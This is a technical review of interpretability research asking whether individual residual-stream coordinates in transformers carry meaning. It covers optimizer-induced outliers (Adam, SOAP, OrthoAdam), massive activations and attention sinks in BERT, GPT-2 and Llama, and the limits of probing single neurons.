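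This makes SOAP independent of the axes in which the stream is stored. Rotating the stream by R changes a reading matrix's gradient from G to GRᵀ, and GᵀG to RGᵀGRᵀ. The eigenvectors of GᵀG, the columns of Q, become the columns of RQ. Expressed in these eigenvectors, the gradient is GRᵀRQ = GQ, so Adam receives the same numbers as before. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) also extends its analysis of rotation invariance to SOAP and Shampoo.

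He and colleagues also use the word "kurtosis", but for a different quantity. They first compute the root-mean-square size sⱼ of each coordinate j over all tokens, and then take

[(1/d) Σ sⱼ⁴] / [(1/d) Σ sⱼ²]².

This measure is 1 if every coordinate has the same typical size, and d if a single coordinate accounts for everything. On randomly rotated axes it falls between 1, when the activations spread over many directions, and about 3, when one direction dominates. Its values are not comparable to those in the table above. The measure can also miss meaningful axes. If each coordinate carried its own rare feature and all coordinates had the same typical size, it would be 1, but the token-by-token kurtosis would be high.

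The main comparison used 125-million-parameter models, trained on books and Wikipedia, with three types of transformer block. The first, Pre-LN, is the standard block, with LayerNorm before each sublayer. The second adds a gate to attention that lets heads do nothing, much like softmax-1. The third is the "Outlier Protected" block that He and colleagues propose, which removes the standard normalization layers, scales down what each layer adds to the stream, and normalizes queries and keys instead. Each cell below gives kurtosis averaged over layers, with perplexity in brackets.

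| Block | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁵ | SOAP, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 61.4 (15.40) | 43.6 (15.19) | 5.1 (14.80) |
| Gated attention | 28.8 (14.99) | 16.0 (14.78) | 16.7 (14.65) |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 (14.96) | 6.0 (14.89) | 1.2 (14.71) |

SOAP used the smaller ε, so it should be compared with the first column. In the standard block, SOAP reduced the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and also improved perplexity. That kurtosis is still higher than random axes would give, so some alignment remained. Given the OrthoAdam results, LayerNorm's per-coordinate scales are an obvious candidate for the cause. In the gated block, however, SOAP's kurtosis was no lower than that of Adam with a larger ε.

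Adam divides the averaged gradient by √v + ε. When a weight's gradients are small compared with ε, this divisor hardly depends on v, so the step is nearly proportional to the averaged gradient, as in SGD with momentum. Raising ε therefore turns off Adam's rescaling for some of the weights, and the ε column shows that kurtosis fell in all three blocks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same change reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but made training much slower.

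The Outlier Protected block also kept the peak under 10 at 7 billion parameters, with Adam at its usual ε and the same loss as the standard block. Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes therefore does not produce extreme outliers in every architecture. He and colleagues suggest that the extreme outliers in language models come from combining normalization before each sublayer with an optimizer that rescales each weight separately. The results in the OrthoAdam table mostly fit this explanation.

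### Rotating every weight at once

Rotating Adam's axes makes Adam worse, which would be odd if the axes were dispensable. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, by Tianyue Zhang, Lucas Maes and colleagues, rotates the gradient, lets Adam compute a step, and rotates the step back, as OrthoAdam does. Its broadest setting shuffles all the weights in the network and rotates them in groups of 768. This slowed training of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters by 16%, and of an image transformer by 96%.

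The harm depended on which weights a rotation mixed. Zhang and colleagues also tried two narrower rotations, which mix only some of a matrix's weights together. Output-wise rotation, which mixes the weights leading into the same output unit, did no harm, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Input-wise rotation, which mixes the weights leaving the same input unit, did some harm, but less than rotating the whole matrix.

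Rotating the residual stream involves both output-wise and input-wise mixing. It turns a reading matrix W into WRᵀ, which mixes the entries in each row. These entries all lead into the same unit of the layer, so the mixing is output-wise, the harmless kind. A writing matrix V becomes RV, which mixes the entries in each column. These entries all leave the same unit, so the mixing is input-wise. But the input-wise experiment also applied to reading matrices, where it mixed weights belonging to different MLP neurons or different attention dimensions. Some or all of the harm may come from there, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rotating the residual stream. The independent-rotations model of Elhage and colleagues came close to isolating it, and its loss matched the baseline.

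When Zhang and colleagues rotated the whole weight matrix of each part of GPT-2, the token embedding was harmed the most. The harm became unnoticeable when they mixed weights only within each token, which is what a rotation of the residual stream does. They conjecture that the damage has to do with how much token frequencies vary. Adam gives a rare token's weights larger steps relative to their gradients, and it can't do this if each entry it rescales mixes rare and common tokens. If they are right, Adam benefits from having separate axes for tokens but gains little from separate residual coordinates.

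The matrices that compute attention values are an exception. Rotating them hurt more than rotating most other parts. Using only output-wise rotation, which mixes a value matrix's weights from different residual coordinates, did not help. Adam seems to gain a little from the residual axes here, though output-wise rotation of the whole model did not hurt.

Some rotations speed up training. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the singular vectors of each layer's gradient every 250 steps and ran Adam in those axes, and GPT-2 trained faster than it did without rotation. This is consistent with SOAP's better perplexity and suggests that the axes in which the weights are stored are convenient for Adam but not the best available.

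### What follows from removing the outliers

An outlier coordinate is both very large and aligned with an axis, and these experiments mainly bear on the alignment. An identity in the paper by He and colleagues makes it possible to separate the two. Scale the activations so that their mean square is 1, and let Mᵢⱼ be the average over tokens of xᵢxⱼ. Then

kurtosis + (1/d) Σ Mᵢⱼ² = d × (average of cos² over all pairs of tokens),

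where the sum runs over i ≠ j, the kurtosis is theirs, and the cosines are exact if all token vectors have the same length. The right side does not depend on the choice of axes. It is large when the vectors of different tokens point in similar directions, that is, when the tokens share a large common component. A rotation only moves quantity between the two terms on the left.

Suppose the stream has 768 coordinates and the cosine between any two tokens is 0.8. The right side is then 768 × 0.64 ≈ 492. If the common component lies along one axis, the kurtosis is nearly this large. If a component of the same size lies in a random direction, the kurtosis is only about 2.3. A cosine of 0.8 is realistic. In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8 in the same layer where kurtosis peaked above 1,000.

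OrthoAdam's low kurtosis and smaller largest value (43.5, compared with Adam's 432) are therefore both compatible with a very large component in a direction not aligned with the coordinates, as in the independent-rotations model of Elhage and colleagues. If the Adam model's outlier of 432 moved to a random direction in 768 dimensions, the largest entry would drop to about 53, because the largest entry of a random unit vector in that space is about 3.4/√768. OrthoAdam may well have shrunk the component too, but we can't tell from these numbers. SGD's largest values of 13 to 18 are better evidence that the optimizer affects size, because both SGD models were also close to Gaussian, so their vectors must have been shorter.

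*S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to quantize, argues that the dominant directions in a model carry meaning but that their extreme magnitudes are "predominantly optimization artifacts". It cites as evidence that outliers disappear without loss of performance when training uses rotated axes. This shows that the directions' alignment with the coordinates is an artifact, but not that their magnitudes are, because rotated training would remove the outliers from the coordinates even if every magnitude stayed the same.

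There is strong evidence that transformers don't need large values to lie on coordinate axes. Several groups removed most or all of this alignment by different means, and their models predicted text as well as before or better. The evidence is limited to fairly small models. The largest one trained with OrthoAdam had 1.4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues left SOAP at larger scales to future work.

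The claim that the outlier coordinates mean nothing needs much more evidence than this. Kaul and colleagues hypothesize that they "do not correspond to any meaningful feature in the input sequence", because the same coordinates are outliers whatever the text. But a coordinate can always be large and still vary with the text in an informative way. For example, a value that moves between 50 and 60 depending on how common the next word is would look like a fixed outlier in a plot of many texts. Whether a coordinate is informative depends on how its value changes from token to token, and none of the experiments above measured that.

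Retraining also cannot show that a coordinate is useless in the original model. Another random seed would move the outlier to a different coordinate and change the roles of most MLP neurons, yet no one concludes that the neurons in a given model are meaningless. The models that Dettmers and colleagues studied broke down when they zeroed the outliers. A model trained differently may perform the same function with an oblique direction, in which case Adam only determined which direction performs it.

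Matched models would allow a better test than anyone has run on them so far. Researchers could search the Adam model's coordinates for nameable properties, using random directions as a control, and then repeat the search on the SGD or OrthoAdam model. The second search would check the method, because coordinates in those models should do no better than random directions. If coordinates beat random directions only in the Adam model, then Adam would be making them more meaningful, even if their special status is an artifact of the optimizer. The search should include ordinary coordinates as well as outliers, because a kurtosis of 140 is weak evidence about the ordinary ones. The LessWrong researchers mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with the outlier coordinates in their Adam model, but they give no numbers.

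## The outlier coordinates of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama

If Adam makes any coordinates meaningful, the outliers are the first ones to check, because they differ most from random directions. *From Attention to Activation* hypothesizes that they carry nothing meaningful. Other studies found outliers whose values follow how common a word is, and fine-tuned models in which a single outlier was enough to classify a sentence. The studies disagree partly because they examined different kinds of outliers. Some are large at nearly every token, while others are enormous at the first token and ordinary elsewhere. Outliers also differ in whether their large values are constant or vary with the text.

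### Removing two coordinates from BERT

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) begins with BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in masked words. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm that normalizes the stream itself, multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Kovaleva and colleagues searched for coordinates whose scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates, 308 and 381, met this criterion. To remove a coordinate, they set its scale and bias to zero in all 12 layers. Removing both coordinates changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

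Removing the two coordinates raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, while removing a random pair raised it to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, removing the outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Kovaleva and colleagues also removed the coordinates after fine-tuning BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Scores dropped by 8.6 to 44.1 points across tasks, while removing random pairs lowered them by about one point at most. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) replicated the result, with accuracy on deciding whether one sentence follows from another falling from 84.5% to 58.4%.

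BERT relies on these coordinates, but they do not necessarily represent anything in particular. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed them before fine-tuning instead of after it, scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. The other 766 coordinates therefore either already contain the information needed for the tasks or can acquire it during fine-tuning.

BERT is also a poor test of what Adam does, because its architecture might produce outliers under any optimizer. In newer models, LayerNorm's scales can be merged into neighboring weight matrices after training, but not in BERT, where the scaled values also bypass those matrices along the residual stream. BERT's architecture therefore favors the coordinate axes even in the finished model. It doesn't favor particular coordinates, though, since two public releases of BERT-base have their outliers in different positions and with opposite signs.

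### Common words and rare words

Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT-base on Wikipedia text and, in each layer, correlated the sizes of coordinates 308 and 381 with the token's frequency in a corpus like BERT's training data. The correlations were much higher than for random coordinates. For 381, the correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where removing the coordinate also did the most damage, so BERT may well use it for something related to frequency. For 308, the correlation was strong in the early layers but weak in the last ones, where removing the coordinate hurt masked-word prediction most.

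A few tokens are far more common than the rest, so they alone could produce a correlation with frequency. For example, a coordinate that responded only to full stops and commas would correlate with frequency. Puccetti and colleagues found the same overall trend when they repeated the analysis without BERT's special start and separator tokens, but they kept ordinary punctuation in the data.

They also tested whether frequency causes the outliers by training three smaller BERT models from the same initial weights:

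- The first saw a separator token after every sentence. Its accuracy was 79.6%, and 66.9% without its most important outlier, coordinate 378.
- The second saw about a tenth as many separators. Removing the same coordinate, 378, lowered its accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%.
- For the third, they replaced many common tokens with random rare ones. Its accuracy was 76.8%, and removing either of its two outliers cost at most 2.4 points.

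The third model supports their conclusion that skewed word frequencies contribute to the outliers. But it was trained on damaged text and performed worse overall, which they acknowledge may explain part of the effect. The second model is harder to reconcile with their view that the separator's high frequency matters, because the outlier mattered more when there were fewer separators. They suggest that the model depended more heavily on the separator because it had only one.

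Token frequency can't be the whole cause. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in transformers trained on protein sequences and audio, which they attribute to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they did find outliers in an image transformer, which has no vocabulary. Removing two of its coordinates lowered accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

### One coordinate can decide how similar two words look

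Outliers matter for interpretability even if they mean nothing, because they distort measurements on the whole vector. Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split this number into one contribution per coordinate,

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and averaged each contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest coordinate supplied 3% of the average cosine. In BERT's layer 11 it supplied 88%, and in layer 11 of XLNet, another language model, 99.6%. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates together supplied 97%.

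The average cosine in layer 11 of BERT was 0.506, and the top coordinate contributed 0.884 × 0.506 ≈ 0.45 to it. That coordinate therefore holds at least 45% of the squared length of a typical vector. If it is removed, the next normalization makes all the other coordinates about a third larger. This rescaling may cause some of the damage reported in *BERT Busters*.

Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed the cosines without the top coordinate to check whether it was just a large constant. A constant would raise every cosine by about the same amount, so it would do little harm to comparisons. In BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. The top coordinate must therefore vary from token to token, and it largely determined which pairs looked similar. In all four models, the outliers responded especially to full stops, the first position in the text,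 or both.

Their next experiment set single coordinates to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect. Kovaleva and colleagues saw XLNet's loss rise from 5.2 to 8.4 after removing two coordinates, but they removed them in every layer. In BERT, they found that removal in the last layer alone did little. A coordinate can therefore matter in the early layers and still be present, but unused, near the end.

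The remedy is to subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. After this step, cosine similarities agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. The ordinary coordinates evidently held information about word meaning that the outliers had obscured.

### Reading a label off one coordinate

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, make the strongest case that outliers carry information. They fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, such as whether a film review is positive. In each fine-tuned model they took the coordinate with the highest variance across sentences, found the best cutoff on training data, and classified new sentences by whether the coordinate was above or below it. They did the same with every other coordinate. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged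 over the five tasks.

| Model | Whole model | Highest-variance coordinate | Best single coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 | 81.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 | 87.7 |

In GPT-2, the highest-variance coordinate, a single number per sentence, does nearly as well as the whole model. In BERT and RoBERTa that coordinate does much worse, but some other coordinate does almost as well as the full model. The last column somewhat overstates how well a single coordinate does, because it reports the best of hundreds.

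These coordinates clearly vary with the input and track a nameable property. But Rudman and colleagues did not test random directions, and there is reason to think those would do well too. Fine-tuning on a yes-or-no task pushes the two classes apart along some direction, and if they move far enough apart, many coordinates will separate them. The task may also cause the high variance, since a coordinate that takes very different values for "yes" and "no" has a high variance. In BERT, the number of coordinates with at least five times the average variance rose from 2 before fine-tuning to 62 across the fine-tuned models.

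GPT-2 fits this explanation less well. Its three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not create them, though it raised the variance of the largest from 619 to 3,512. Fine-tuning probably wrote the label into coordinates that were already large, so we can infer little from this about what they carried before. Rudman and colleagues also did not test whether changing the coordinate changes the classification, so they did not show that the model uses it to decide.

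### Massive activations are constants that the model needs

Llama has more extreme outliers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In LLaMA-2 7B, such values occur in only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

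Dettmers and colleagues had earlier studied a different kind of outlier, a coordinate that is large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA-2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them carried a massive activation.

Sun and colleagues then ran two experiments on the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. In one they set them to zero, and in the other they set each to its own average over 100 texts. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

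| Change | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The third row shows that the model depends on the four values being present, but not on their small variations from text to text. This rules out the reading, which the second row alone might suggest, that these four numbers hold much of the model's knowledge. Sun and colleagues therefore describe them as biases, meaning fixed numbers that the model adds regardless of the input.

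Normalization helps explain the collapse. In the 7B model the two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507. If both occur at the first token, its vector has a root-mean-square size of about 46. Normalization then shrinks an ordinary entry of 0.2 to 0.004, so later layers receive almost nothing from this token except two fixed numbers. Setting these two numbers to zero makes the other entries many times larger after normalization, which gives later layers a strong signal that never occurred in training. Replacing the values with their averages avoids this problem and is the better test of whether a coordinate carries information.

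Still, these constant values appear only at certain tokens. Coordinate 1415 is enormous at the first token and small at most others, so it marks a position in the text, which is a property we can name. The averaging experiment doesn't change which tokens have the large values.

### Attention sinks

In LLaMA-2 7B, the marked tokens receive most of the attention from layer 3 onward, right after the massive activations appear. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks because heads put their spare attention there. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. When they trained a model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to each other, the sink moved to the fifth token.

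Similarly, Puccetti and colleagues found that in BERT, tokens with large values in outlier coordinates 308 and 381 tended to be the ones that most other tokens attended to. For random coordinates, the correlation was about zero.

Sinks and outliers can nevertheless occur separately. In the OrthoAdam experiments, softmax-1 nearly removed the first-token sink but left the outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes another group's experiment, which suppressed the massive activations while the sinks persisted. Sun and colleagues found that models given explicit attention bias parameters did not develop massive activations. Massive activations therefore look like one way of building a sink, and models can do without them.

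Two papers from 2026 trace how the first token acquires its large values. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, start from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Every other token receives an average over several different vectors, which partly cancel. In a simple model, the vectors have length 1 and share a common component of size α, and a token attends to them with weights pᵢ. The expected squared length of the attention output is then

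α² + (1 − α²) Σ pᵢ².

For the first token the sum is 1, so the squared length is 1. With α = 0.5 and attention spread evenly over eight tokens, the squared length is about 0.34. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at token 64. The MLP layers then amplify this difference into a large vector that points the same way for every text. The process doesn't depend on what the first token is. When Peng and colleagues left out the special start token, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads with a sink at the first token hardly changed beyond the first two layers.

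Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that the amplification depends on a single coordinate. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894 of the input to the second layer's MLP. In one text of five random tokens, its normalized value was 8.8 at the first token and at most about 1 in magnitude at the other four. The MLP produced values of around 400 only at the first token.

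The response is so large because Llama's MLP multiplies two functions of its input:

output = W_down(SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h),

where h is the normalized stream vector, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If one entry x of h is very large, both factors grow in proportion to x, so the output grows as x². Multiplying the entry by 9 makes the output about 81 times larger. Mao and colleagues worked out from the weights how strongly each of the 8,192 MLP neurons contributes to this growth when coordinate 894 is large. Nearly all of it comes from one neuron, whose output weights have the same few large entries as the massive activation.

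To confirm this, they fed the MLP random vectors and swapped the largest entry into a chosen coordinate. Massive activations appeared when that coordinate was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. Coordinate 894 has a known trigger (being the first token) and a known use, and no BERT outlier has both. But they compared it only with other coordinates. The neuron reads h through its weight vectors, so an oblique direction closer to those vectors might drive it just as well.

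### Why it is coordinate 357 in one model and 110 in another

McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410m, each trained from a different random seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one copy, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In a copy that they followed through training, the coordinates that finished largest had been the largest since about step 4,000 of 143,000. In a smaller model of theirs, the three largest coordinates were the same for ten unrelated texts.

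The values last because of Adam. McClendon and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A coordinate stays large only if the gradient pushes the weights that write to it upward faster than decay shrinks them. In Pythia-410m, this push was about 0.0001 before Adam's rescaling, far below the decay rate of 0.01. Rescaling, which enlarges small but persistent gradients, raised it above the decay rate. As the decay rate increased, peak activations fell roughly as one over its square root.

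Large coordinates may be useful because they make a vector long, regardless of which coordinates they are. Normalization divides by a vector's length, so a long vector receives smaller gradients, which limits the effect of the many gradients that flow back to the first token. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time from a 51-million-parameter model. The gradient reaching the sink token rose as its vector got shorter, whichever large coordinates they removed. That model had many coordinates of similar size, so the result may not carry over to Llama, where two coordinates dominate.

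### Testing outliers against random directions

The hypothesis that outliers match no feature of the input is nearly right for massive activations. Their values are constant, and the coordinates that hold them depend on the seed, although the activations do mark positions. The hypothesis does not hold for BERT's outliers, which track word frequency, or for the largest outlier in the fine-tuned GPT-2, which tracks the task's label.

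None of the studies above compared these coordinates with random directions, so it is still unknown whether the coordinates track anything better than random directions do. Puccetti and colleagues compared them with random coordinates, which is too easy a test. Suppose one of 768 coordinates varies ten times as much as the others. A random coordinate contains none of the outlier's variation. A random direction has a component of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 along the outlier, so it picks up 0.36 units of the outlier's variation and about 1 unit from everything else, which gives it a correlation of about 0.34 with the outlier. Any property that the outlier tracks would show up in most random directions at about a third of the strength.

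The effect is even stronger for massive activations. In LLaMA-2 7B, a random direction would typically have a value of around 46 at the first token and less than 1 at an ordinary one. We could therefore use almost any direction to distinguish the first token from ordinary ones, so a coordinate's success at this task is not evidence that it is special.

Coordinate 275 in a GPT-2-scale model after 600 training steps is the clearest example of an outlier that carries a variable. Its value at the last layer reflects how uncertain the model is, and MLP neurons raise or lower this value depending on the context. When it is strongly negative, the prediction moves toward the overall word frequencies in the training text. This fits the proposal by Macocco and colleagues that last-layer outliers produce a default prediction of frequent words.

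Coordinate 275 seems to have become the outlier because the random initial vector for "the" happened to have an entry of −3.7 there. That entry accounts for only about 2% of the vector's squared length, so it may explain why the effect concentrated on this coordinate rather than another, but not why it concentrated on a single axis. The coordinate also holds only part of the variable, since the direction that best reproduces the word frequencies puts about half of its weight on coordinate 275 and a quarter each on 360 and 573. If those proportions are right, the model's uncertainty direction lies about 35 degrees from the nearest axis. The evidence is informal and comes from one training run, but it suggests that even an outlier with an identifiable role may be only the largest component of a direction that isn't aligned with any axis.

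## Grammar neurons in BERT's hidden states

Most residual coordinates are not outliers, and a separate line of research looks for grammatical information in them. Researchers take BERT's vector for a word and test which of its 768 coordinates distinguish nouns from verbs, or singulars from plurals. They call these residual coordinates "neurons", although they are not MLP neurons. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, define a neuron as one dimension of a representation, even when the representation is the output of a whole transformer block.

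The basic tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the model's vectors while the model stays fixed. A probe trained on the whole vector can show that the vector encodes a property. To find which coordinates encode it, researchers rank the coordinates and measure how well a probe does with only the highest-ranked ones.

### Three ways to rank coordinates

Durrani and colleagues rank coordinates by the weights of a linear probe, a method that goes back to *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). They joined the outputs of BERT's embedding layer and its 12 transformer layers into one vector of 13 × 768 = 9,984 entries and trained the probe to minimize

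−Σ log P(tag | x) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²,

where θ holds the probe's weights. The L1 penalty ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and pushes many of them to zero. The L2 penalty ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of their squares and spreads weight over coordinates that carry the same information. The coordinates with the largest absolute weights rank highest.

To check the ranking, they kept 20% of the coordinates, set the others to zero and measured the trained probe's accuracy. The table gives the results for BERT in percent. Chunking marks the phrases in a sentence, and CCG tags describe a word's syntactic role.

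| Task | All | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| Word meaning category | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Chunking | 95.0 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| CCG tags | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 |

The 28.5% for part of speech comes from a probe that had learned to use all 9,984 inputs and then lost four-fifths of them, so it doesn't show that random coordinates contain little about part of speech. When Durrani and colleagues retrained the probe on the top coordinates alone, 400 of them (4%) gave 95.9% on part of speech, and 1,500 were enough for CCG tags. The fair comparison is a probe retrained on the same number of random coordinates, which Durrani and colleagues suspect would do decently on CCG tags.

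They also tested for memorization by giving each word an arbitrary label and training the probe to predict it. Accuracy on the real labels was higher than on the arbitrary ones by 14.5 points with all coordinates and by 31.7 points with the top 400. The smaller probe therefore relied less on memorizing words, but this does not show whether the coordinates are better than other directions.

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) ranks BERT's coordinates by how much they improve the prediction of a grammatical property. The procedure starts with the best single coordinate and keeps adding whichever one helps most on held-out words. Picking 50 coordinates this way for a single property would mean training about 38,400 ordinary neural probes. The paper instead fits one Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each class, such as past-tense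 verbs. Deleting the other coordinates' entries from the mean and covariance matrix then gives the Gaussian for any subset, with no retraining.

Across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 coordinates in multilingual BERT's final layer were enough on average, and adding more helped little. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, needed about 10. Two BERT coordinates largely separated the English past and present tenses.

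The third ranking needs no probe. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) average the vectors of each class and rank coordinates by how far the averages differ. They tested each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In some of them, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own best coordinates, so high accuracy may reflect a good probe rather than a good choice of coordinates. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* supports this. Its 2022 comparison gave different probes the same randomly chosen sets of ten BERT coordinates, and the newer probe beat the linear one in 99% of cases.

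### Why an L2 probe is blind to rotation

A linear probe with weights θ depends on a vector x only through the products θ·x. If we rotate the vectors to Rx, a probe with weights Rθ computes the same products, because (Rθ)·(Rx) = θ·x, and has the same L2 penalty, because rotation preserves length. The best achievable accuracy is therefore the same on the original and rotated axes. (Durrani and colleagues trained their probe with Adam for ten epochs, so in practice even an L2 probe would depend slightly on the axes.) High accuracy from an L2 probe on the whole vector is thus no evidence that individual coordinates are meaningful.

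The L1 penalty depends on the axes. It is 1 for the weights (1, 0), but 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation turns them into (0.71, 0.71). In 768 dimensions, the penalty on a weight vector of length 1 is 1 if the vector lies on an axis and 27.7 if it is spread evenly across all axes. An L1 probe therefore does better when the property lies on a few axes. Keeping only the top k coordinates has the same effect, because a rotation changes which values the probe can use.

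For example, suppose plural nouns differ from singular ones by a shift of 10 along some direction, and every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the direction is an axis, one coordinate moves by 10 and separates the two classes almost perfectly. If the shift is spread evenly, each coordinate moves by only 10/√768 ≈ 0.36. Adding up k such coordinates gives a shift of 0.36k and noise of √k, so the separation in noise units is 0.36√k:

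| Coordinates used | Separation, shift on one axis | Separation, shift spread evenly | Accuracy, shift spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 10 | 0.36 | 57% |
| Best 77 | 10 | 3.2 | 94% |
| All 768 | 10 | 10 | nearly 100% |

An L2 probe on all 768 coordinates gives the same result whether or not the property is aligned with the axes, while ranking the coordinates distinguishes the two cases. But a tenth of the coordinates is enough for 94% accuracy even when the property has no relation to the axes.

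Ranking coordinates helps least when the difference between classes is spread evenly across them. A random direction is uneven by chance, and the 35 largest of its 768 entries by magnitude hold about a quarter of its squared length. With a shift of 10 noise units between the classes, those 35 coordinates would separate them by about 5 noise units, enough for over 99% accuracy. Real noise is not independent across coordinates, so the numbers would differ for BERT. Still, arbitrary axes could produce a similar finding that 35 coordinates suffice.

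The number of coordinates needed also depends on how strong the property is. If the property is spread evenly, 95% accuracy takes about 84 coordinates for a shift of 10 but only 21 for a shift of 20. Durrani and colleagues found that interjections need fewer coordinates than plural proper nouns and call them more localized, but interjections may be easier to tell apart from other words. A difference in strength may also explain why fastText needs 10 coordinates and BERT needs 35.

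### Encoded but perhaps not used

A probe shows that a model encodes information, but the model may not use it. Antverg and Belinkov therefore changed the top-ranked coordinates inside multilingual BERT and looked at the word it then predicted. A successful change would keep the verb but change its tense, for example turning "makes" into "made".

In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 to zero did not affect the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted punctuation or common words such as "and".

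Their second method moves the top coordinates from the average of one class toward the average of the other, with larger steps for higher-ranked coordinates. For Spanish gender in layer 2, they moved the 50 coordinates that their own ranking put first. The model then got 49% of the words wrong, and for 37% of all words it produced the right word with the wrong gender, as intended. Zeroing the same 50 coordinates caused errors on only 1% of the words, and none were of the intended kind.

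These results are good evidence that the model uses the information, but weak evidence that it uses those coordinates in particular. If BERT kept gender only in those 50 coordinates, zeroing them should have damaged that information. Moving them adds part of the direction from one class average to the other. If that direction were random relative to the axes, its 50 largest entries would hold about a third of its squared length, 50 random entries about 6.5%, and the 50 smallest almost nothing. We would then expect moving the top-ranked coordinates to work best, random ones to work slightly, and bottom-ranked ones not to work at all, which is what Antverg and Belinkov found.

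The overlap between languages has a similar explanation. Of the top 100 coordinates for grammatical number in Spanish, 70 are also in the top 100 for French, compared with 13 expected by chance. This suggests that the model represents number in a similar direction in both languages, but similar directions share many of their large entries on any set of axes.

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) applies the same idea to the choice of output language. Its method finds the coordinates that differ most between an intermediate layer and the final one, or between English and the target language, and changes only those to steer the model. Most coordinates differ little and a few differ a lot. A random direction also has a few entries well above the typical size, so only much larger differences would suggest that the coordinate axes are special.

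### The rotation control in image models

Computer vision researchers encountered the problem earlier. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) examined the images that most strongly activate a unit in an image classifier, a common way to label units. These images usually had something in common, such as a round stroke in handwritten digits, but the images that scored highest along a random direction had just as much in common. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents, though they relied on visual inspection without a numerical score.

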